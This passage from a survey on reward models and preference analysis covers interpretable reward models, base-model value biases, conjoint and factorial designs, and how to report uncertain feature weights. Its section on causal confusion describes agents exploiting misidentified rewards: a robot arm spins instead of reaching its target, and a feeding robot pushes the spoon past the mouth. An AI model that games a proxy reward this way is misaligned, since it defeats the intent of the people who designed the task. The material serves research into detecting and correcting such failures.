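On several leading reward models, comparisons of averages gave much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. RATE's result for length depends on how GPT-4o changes an answer's length. When it lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, for example, it added explanations. Padding the list with repetition might have produced a different effect. The meaning of style control similarly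 depends on what an editor would cut.

### Reading the weights inside a network

RATE treats the reward model as a closed box. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead build a reward model, called SARM, whose internal weights people can read. They start with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in pairs of answers. They train it on the internal activity of a language model as it reads web text, and then attach it, frozen, to the middle of that language model. Finally, they train the layers below it and one weight per feature on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. The score of an answer is

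$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer.

GPT-4o then reads passages that activate each feature and describes the feature. One it described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one it described as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080. This design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, while a larger conventional reward model scored 71.8.

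The weights are exact, but the feature descriptions are approximate. A feature labelled "ethical considerations", with a weight of +0.00071, is also active on a stock sentence inviting the user to ask more questions, so its positive weight may partly reward polite endings. Training also adjusts the layers below the features, so some of what the network learned from the votes affects when each feature is active and doesn't appear in these feature weights.

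The researchers also multiplied the weight of a feature related to safety. This raised the scores of preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed the scores of other answers. Under the formula, changing a feature's weight changes the score wherever that feature is active, so the test confirms that the feature is active mainly on safe answers. It doesn't show why training gave the feature its original weight.

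*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and selects features before training. It compares how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected answers, then keeps the 128 with the largest difference in each direction. A small network computes a score from how strongly these features are active. This method uses less than 1% as many trainable parameters as conventional reward models. However, the selection does not distinguish features that influenced raters from features that only accompany what they liked.

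### A large share of the score can have little effect

In a conventional reward model, each layer adds two contributions to a running total, and the score is a weighted sum of the final total. A researcher can therefore divide the score among the model's components, which is called *linear attribution*. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these shares with the results of *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and records the change in score.

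Ranking components by their shares and ranking them by the effect of patching gave different orders in two widely used reward models, each with 64 components, so the shares don't show which components matter. The rank correlations averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. For one pair of answers, a component in the last layer had the largest share, 5.6 points, yet patching it had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points, although its share was unremarkable. Later layers build on what the first layer passes to them, so the first-layer component's share doesn't reflect its full influence.

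These averages come from only three pairs of answers per reward model, so the evidence is thin. Nadaf suggests that patching late components has little effect because other parts of the network compensate. That can't fully explain the result for the last layer, which has no later layer to compensate for it. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the measurements, for example if two answers of different lengths don't line up when one replaces the other. Still, a component's share of the score is different from the effect of changing it, so a researcher who wants to know the effect has to measure it.

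Even a measured effect may have nothing to do with human raters. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that adjusts a chatbot's sparse features to fit a preference dataset. They then switched off its adjustments to one group of features at a time and measured how much worse the fit became.

| Adjustments switched off | Penalty, smaller chatbot | Penalty, larger chatbot |
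|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Features for ethics, safety and honesty | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Features for style and formatting | 5.12 | 3.21 |

A reward model, rather than people, made the choices in this dataset, a version of UltraFeedback, so the results don't show that human raters reward style more than honesty.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses simulations to show how an explanation can mislead when a reward model predicts preferences well for the wrong reasons. In one task, a robot arm had to move its tip to a target. The researchers generated preferences from a true reward that depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The reward model also received joint angles and speeds, which had no direct effect on the true reward.

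On new pairs of attempts, the reward model picked the preferred one 96.6% of the time. Yet an arm trained to maximize the learned reward folded up and spun very fast, reaching the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for an arm trained on the true reward. The researchers found that one of the speeds used as an input raised the learned reward. This correctly explained the reward model, but anyone who took it as an explanation of the preferences would have wrongly concluded that the rater liked spinning. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the arm's behaviour but made the reward model's predictions only slightly more accurate.

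In another task, a robot had to feed someone with a spoon. Most attempts in the training data approached the mouth from the front, so few showed the spoon going too far. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon toward the back of the head, even past the mouth. It predicted 97.6% of new preferences correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

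When the reward is known, researchers can also check what a language model has learned. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small language models on a reward computed from a published list of how positive or negative words are. They then estimated the reward from each model's internal activity and compared the estimate with the list. Researchers have no comparable list of what human raters value.

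### Leanings from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from a *base model*, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, which has leanings before it is trained on any rater votes. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for these leanings in ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of openly available language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

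Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Llama version ranked variants of "Freedom" first and the Gemma version ranked variants of "Love" first, so at least one of these top rankings didn't match the raters' overall preference.

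The ten reward models could have differed in other ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own using the same data and settings. When they trained on Skywork, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The original language models showed the same difference in how likely they were to produce the words, even before instruction tuning.

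Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap, and with another data source it mostly disappeared after about 100,000. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others after that many. A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from other researchers still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

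The leanings may persist because preference datasets rarely test them. These datasets mostly contain long answers to practical questions, so the votes provide little evidence about whether "love" is a better one-word answer than "freedom". The base model can determine the reward model's preference where the votes don't, much as a ridge penalty determines how weight is split between two identical features. If so, leanings from the base model should be weaker in the kinds of comparison that raters made often.

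The choice of base model also affects how reward models judge full-length answers. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model or its relatives. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that changing only the base model, with the same small training set, produced large differences in performance.

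Reward models can differ even when they share a base model and training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same data, using one frozen copy of Gemma. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, a typical spread of about 2 points. Some of this spread may come from the undetermined constant for each question, which would not change any predicted choice.

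### Testing the explanation on people

A reward model's leanings can at least suggest what to test on people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, use of lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They gave the pairs to four reward models trained on Skywork and to people. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

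The reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement is due to the small group size. If 60% of people prefer one version of an answer, the majority of a random group of three will prefer the other version 35% of the time, so even a model that always matched the preference of most people would often disagree with the recorded majority.

Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and conflicted with people on only about 15% of those pairs, so their preference for lists mostly matched people's. They also favoured jargon and vagueness, but conflicted with people on more than half of the pairs testing those features. We would expect roughly that rate if people were indifferent to both, so it doesn't prove that people dislike either.

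In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, when only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have accompanied something else the original raters liked, such as expertise, and the double rewrites would have separated the two. But different people judged the rewrites, and they saw different questions, so either difference could also explain the result.

A developer who finds that a reward model favours jargon could first train a second one on the same votes from a different base model. If the second model doesn't favour jargon, the preference probably came from the first one's base model. If it does, the preference could come from the votes or from something both base models share. The developer could then check whether jargon predicts the raters' votes after accounting for other features, and ask some of the same raters to choose between answers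 that differ only in jargon.

This order saves money because people judge only the features that pass the cheaper checks. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, far less than that many human judgments would cost. But a search that starts from a reward model can miss features that raters care about but the model never learned, so the developer should also test features that raters mention.

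The results on people also affect what the developer should do next. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse, which reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. This correction makes sense for jargon if people don't want it, but for lists it could remove a preference that the models had learned correctly.

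## What kinds of data would pin the weights down?

The most direct way to separate two correlated features is to collect choices between answers in which they are not correlated. A developer who suspects that raters like jargon, lists or length can show them answers in which that feature varies independently of the others, instead of relying on whatever chatbots happen to write. Watching people in several environments, timing their choices, letting them pick the best of three answers or asking for their reasons can also narrow the range of possible weights.

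### Varying length and facts independently

A *factorial design* includes every combination of the features' levels. A researcher could separate length from informativeness by writing four answers to the question about basil: short with few facts, short with many, long with few and long with many. Suppose raters compare the four answers and produce these results.

| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds |
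|---|---|---|
| Long over short, both with few facts | 45% | −0.20 |
| Long over short, both with many facts | 55% | 0.20 |
| Many facts over few, both short | 70% | 0.85 |
| Many facts over few, both long | 78% | 1.25 |

The average effect of length is zero, and that of the extra facts is 1.05 in log-odds. In ordinary chatbot data, most pairs would compare a long answer with many facts to a short one with few. The long answer would win 74% of the time, which is also a log-odds of 1.05, and the analyst could not tell whether the length or the facts were responsible.

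The design also shows that the effect of length depends on how many facts an answer contains. Extra length hurts an answer with few facts, presumably because it is padding, and helps one with many, perhaps because it leaves room to explain them. With 400 votes on each of the two length comparisons, the researcher would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Those votes should cover many questions, since preferences on a single question, such as one about basil, might not hold for others.

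### Are such cases too strange?

*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains why Brunswik, whose lens model inspired policy capturing, objected to factorial designs. People learn to judge in a world where features are correlated, and they substitute one feature for another when the first is missing or unreliable. Factorial designs remove these correlations, so they may create cases that could never exist, and people may judge those cases differently. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample real cases instead, or to preserve the real correlations in made-up ones, an approach called *representative design*.

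Few researchers followed this advice. Dhami and colleagues reviewed the policy-capturing literature and found 98 studies that used made-up cases. Of these, 76 combined the features factorially, and only two of the 76 removed unrealistic combinations.

The nine studies that compared made-up cases with real ones disagree about whether this matters. In one, 18 San Diego judges set bail in made-up cases, and three features significantly affected the amounts. In 105 real hearings before five of those judges, only one feature did. But the number of significant features depends on statistical power, as Beckstead's reanalysis of the pig experiment showed, and real cases also contain things that nobody recorded. In another study, 19 arbitrators gave features the same order of importance in made-up police disputes as in real teacher disputes.

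A 1990 study of car buying is more informative because it changed little except the correlations between features. In two sessions a month apart, 62 students rated 18 made-up cars with uncorrelated features and the same cars altered to have plausible correlations. Their weights on two of the five features differed significantly between the sessions, and two further studies replicated the result. Lane, Murphy and Marques had found no such change, but their study was small enough to have missed one. The two sets of weights in the car study predicted the students' ratings of other cars equally well, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the shift.

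One compromise is to build cases from real statistics. Dhami and Mumpower describe a study in which 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways on ten features, with values and correlations taken mostly from highway department records. This makes the cases realistic but preserves the collinearity. A researcher could instead weaken the correlations and drop only the impossible combinations. Lowering a correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the variance inflation factor from 5.3 to 1.3, which recovers most of the lost precision without making the features completely independent.

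Which cases are realistic also depends on how the developer will use the weights. If the goal is to predict votes on today's chatbot answers, those answers are the best sample. But reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot toward whatever scores well, which may include combinations of features that were rare when raters voted. For example, a chatbot might learn to write long answers with almost no facts if the reward model gives length too much weight, even though such answers would be odd to show a rater.

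### Conjoint experiments

When options have many features, nobody can test every combination. A *conjoint experiment* picks each option's features at random and asks people to choose between the options. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), worked out what can be inferred from such choices. In their main example, 311 Americans each chose between six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, who varied in age, religion, income and five other attributes. There were 186,624 possible candidates, and the participants saw at most 3,732 of them.

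Their target is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. To define it for income, take a rich candidate and an opponent, and find the probability that a voter chooses the rich candidate. Make that candidate poor, leave everything else alone, and find the probability again. The AMCE is the difference between the two probabilities, averaged over all the other attributes of both candidates:

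$$\text{AMCE} = E\big[P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{rich, rest, opponent}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{poor, rest, opponent})\big]$$

If the researcher draws the attributes independently, the difference between the average win rates of rich and poor candidates is an unbiased estimate of this quantity. The estimate is valid whether people add up weights or use a shortcut, because it requires no assumption about how they decide. It does require that earlier pairs don't affect later choices and that the order of the two profiles doesn't matter. Researchers can partly check both assumptions, for instance by comparing people's first and later choices.

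*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the AMCE as still one of the most common targets of conjoint studies. In the AMCE, the competing option can differ in any way, unlike in the version that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapted for chatbot answers.

In the basil experiment, answers with many facts would win 62% of contests against a randomly chosen answer from the four, and answers with few facts would win 38%. The AMCE of facts is therefore 24 percentage points, and the AMCE of length is zero. If 80% of the answers had many facts, the AMCE of length would rise to 3 points, even though the raters had not changed. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore make the mix of profiles an explicit part of the definition. Researchers can set the mix to match the real world, but they cannot learn how people would judge combinations they exclude, such as doctors without at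 least two years of college, whom the team left out of an experiment on immigration.

### Does a positive average mean that most people want it?

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even if every participant chooses rationally, because it combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. They therefore object that political scientists often interpret AMCEs as majority preferences.

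Suppose five raters compare answers that are short or long, with or without citations. Three of them always choose the shorter answer and, if the lengths are equal, the one without citations. The other two always choose the answer with citations and, if both or neither have them, the shorter one. The table gives each kind of answer's win rate against an answer drawn at random from the four kinds, with votes split evenly between identical answers.

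| | Three raters | Two raters | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| With citations | 37.5% | 75% | 52.5% |
| Without citations | 62.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| AMCE of citations | −25 points | +50 points | +5 points |

Citations have a positive AMCE even though 60% of the raters prefer not to have them. The win rates here are Borda counts, so the AMCE can contradict the majority's preference for the same reason that pooled Bradley-Terry scores can.

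Defenders of the AMCE reply that this is what makes it useful. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so an attribute's effect on the vote depends on how often it outweighs the others. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, yet handedness would decide almost no elections. Its AMCE would be near zero, which correctly describes how little handedness changes a candidate's expected vote share. Defenders also argue that a typical conjoint experiment can't reliably estimate what fraction of people prefer an attribute, because each person makes too few choices.

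The reply is convincing about vote shares, but it doesn't support the majority interpretation. A developer who wants to know whether citations will win more votes among answers like these should use the AMCE. A developer who wants to know what most raters prefer should show each rater several pairs that differ only in citations, then count raters rather than votes. The two could reasonably make opposite decisions about citations.

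Reporting win rates for separate groups makes such splits easier to see, if the researcher knows who belongs to which group. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment on AI regulation, prioritizes these win rates, called *marginal means*, over AMCEs. Its policies varied on three attributes with two options each, such as whether to put safety or innovation first, so there were only eight possible policies.

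### Editing one property of a text

A conjoint profile is a list of attributes, so a researcher can change one and leave the rest alone, but changing one property of a chatbot's answer usually means rewriting the answer, which can change its other properties too.

In the *JudgmentBench* follow-up on length, 12 practising lawyers compared pairs of legal documents. The weaker document in each pair had originally been shorter than the better one, and its new version was longer by about the same number of words. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11 to 41).

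The researchers divide the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$:

$$70.3\% = 50\% + Q + L, \qquad 43.7\% = 50\% + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better documents was associated with length. This assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new version differs from the old one in no other way that matters.

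In the original comparisons, the size of the length difference hardly mattered. The better document won 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 66% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have noticed which document was longer without caring by how much. A weight per hundred words would describe that habit badly, even if the edits had changed nothing but length.

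Edits can also challenge a finding from ordinary votes, such as raters' apparent preference for agreeable answers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to vary how much they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time. AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who used them in place of people would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The human result comes from only 100 pairs, so it is compatible with a modest preference in either direction.

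### What an edit cannot hold fixed

Some properties are linked by definition. An answer's density is its number of facts divided by its number of words, so

$$\log(\text{density}) = \log(\text{facts}) - \log(\text{words})$$

Adding words to an answer must change either the number of facts or their density. No experiment can estimate separate weights for length, number of facts and density, because the rank condition fails for every possible set of answers. The effect of length is the effect of dilution when the number of facts is held fixed, but it includes the effect of the extra facts when density is held fixed, so a researcher has to say which effect the experiment measured.

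Other links between features are looser but still hard to avoid. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that cutting length uniformly can remove informative content, and identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to change along with length. An editor who shortens an answer by deleting "this may depend on the variety" also makes it sound more certain. A second editor could reach the same length by cutting an example instead. If several editors' versions have similar effects, length is a more plausible explanation than any one editor's habits.

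An edit can change how people perceive the parts it leaves alone. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) swapped the "human-written" and "AI-written" labels on pairs of literary texts without changing the texts. Evaluators reversed their judgment of at least one specific quality in about 96% of cases where the swap reversed their choice of text, and in about 1% of cases where it didn't. To check whether an edit left clarity or accuracy unchanged, researchers should therefore ask separate judges who see one version each, not the raters who choose between the two versions.

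A pair that differs in a single obvious way also draws attention to that difference. Hainmueller and colleagues note that people may respond differently when they focus on one attribute than when they weigh several. Varying several features at once, as in a conjoint experiment, makes the feature under test less noticeable.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by selecting answers instead of editing them, but an existing dataset may contain far fewer useful comparisons than its size suggests. *BA-DPO* (2026) points out that if a feature is either present or absent, only pairs in which exactly one answer has it can identify its weight. In MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other in 58.7% of judgments, but only 26.4% meet the same threshold for formatting. The longer answer won by odds of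 2.7 to 1, not adjusted for its other features.

To widen the variation in length, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, drew 25 of their 100 pairs of PRISM answers from the tenth of pairs with the largest length differences. If length differences were normally distributed, this would raise their variance by 57%, so 64% as many ratings would give the same precision.

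Ninety-four people then read the answers or heard a synthetic voice speak them. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the coefficient on length was 4.92 for readers and 3.52 for listeners, on a 100-point scale. The difference was barely statistically significant. Readers and listeners agreed on the better answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. So even a well-estimated weight on length may apply only to one way of presenting the answers.

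An analyst can better separate the effects of length and informativeness by choosing pairs of answers whose difference in length doesn't match their difference in informativeness. Widening the variation in length doesn't separate them, because the longest answers also tend to be the most informative. Suppose the two differences are normally distributed, measured in standard deviations, and correlate at 0.9. If the analyst keeps only the 10% of pairs where the two differences are furthest apart, the correlation falls to 0.62. In a linear model, each rating then provides 3.8 times as much information about each weight. Selecting pairs by their features rather than by the votes doesn't bias the weights if the model is right. But if a language model scored the informativeness, many of the most extreme mismatches will be scoring errors, so someone should check them before raters see them.

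An analyst can also choose each comparison to resolve what earlier votes left uncertain. Suppose two possibilities remain: raters care only about length, with a weight of 0.5 per hundred words, or only about facts, with a weight of 0.5 per fact. If answer A has 400 more words and four more facts than answer B, both explanations predict that A wins 88% of the time, so the vote can't distinguish them. If A has 400 more words but four fewer facts, the first explanation predicts that A wins 88% of the time and the second predicts 12%. A single vote then shifts the odds between the explanations by a factor of 7.4, and two votes for the same answer shift them by a factor of 55.

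*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this idea in simulations. In some tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so calm water often accompanies success in the training data. A reward model may then learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. The paper's method picks the attempt whose ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then ranks it by comparing it with earlier attempts.

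In a task with lava to avoid, agents trained this way earned an average true reward of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Agents trained with a simpler method, which chose individual pairs by how much information each was expected to provide, earned 13.3. But on an easier task they earned 7.3, less than the 12.9 for ordinary learning. Chen and colleagues ran each method only five times and kept the noise in the simulated preferences low, so it isn't clear how well either method would work with people.

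When an analyst actively chooses pairs on which two explanations disagree, the votes can only help decide between those two. If raters care about clarity and neither explanation includes it, votes on those pairs will still favour one of them. Adding some randomly chosen pairs gives the analyst a chance to notice that both explanations predict badly.

### Reporting weights that remain uncertain

When better data aren't available, an analyst can report a range for each weight instead of a single value. In the earlier example of two standardized features that correlate at 0.9, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit best and explain 50% of the variance in the ratings. Among all pairs of weights that explain at least 49%, the weights on length and informativeness each range from 0.18 to 0.82, but their sum ranges only from 0.86 to 1.14. These ranges show that the two features together matter and that their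 shares are in doubt.

Unlike a confidence interval, such a range doesn't shrink as the sample grows. It depends on how much lost fit the analyst will tolerate. If the cutoff is 47% instead of 49%, the weight on length can be anything from −0.05 to 1.05, so even its sign is uncertain. The analyst should choose the cutoff before seeing the range and explain the choice, for example by estimating how much fit the model could be losing through unrecorded features or curved relationships.

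When two features are perfectly correlated, any bounds on their separate weights must come from assumptions. If the weights add up to 0.5 and the analyst assumes raters dislike neither feature, each weight lies between 0 and 0.5. If the analyst states this assumption along with the bounds, readers who think raters dislike padding can reject the bounds.

Analysts can also report how strong an omitted feature would have to be to overturn a result. In linear regression, a fitted weight of 0.3 on length could come entirely from an unrecorded quality that rises by 0.3 per unit of length and that raters weight at 1. It could also come from one that rises by 0.6 and that they weight at 0.5. Analysts can compare these figures with those for the strongest recorded features, though an unrecorded feature could be stronger.

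The legal experiment allows a similar calculation. Suppose the rewriting made the documents better in substance as well as longer, and that this improvement alone lowered the original better document's win rate by $q$ points. The length component is then $13.3 - q/2$ and the remainder is $7.0 + q/2$. If $q$ is 10, length accounts for 8.3 points of the original advantage and everything else for 12.0, so length is no longer the larger component. Length would have no effect only if $q$ were about 27, the entire drop in the win rate.

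Finally, an analyst can test rival explanations on data where the correlation is broken. Chen and colleagues did this in some of their tasks. In one, an agent has to pick up a key. Most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test, so a reward model that has learned to reward yellow objects will fail. Held-out data from the training source would not expose this mistake, just as it barely revealed the problem in the UltraFeedback experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following.

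The lawyers' choices provide the same kind of test. On the original pairs, "pick the longer document" and "pick the better document" are almost the same rule, and each matches about 70% of their choices. On the rewritten pairs, picking the longer document matches 56% of their choices and picking the one intended to be better matches 44%. The difference between those two figures is uncertain with only 12 lawyers, but both are well below 70%. An analyst who tested either rule only on the original pairs would therefore have overestimated how well it describes the lawyers' choices.
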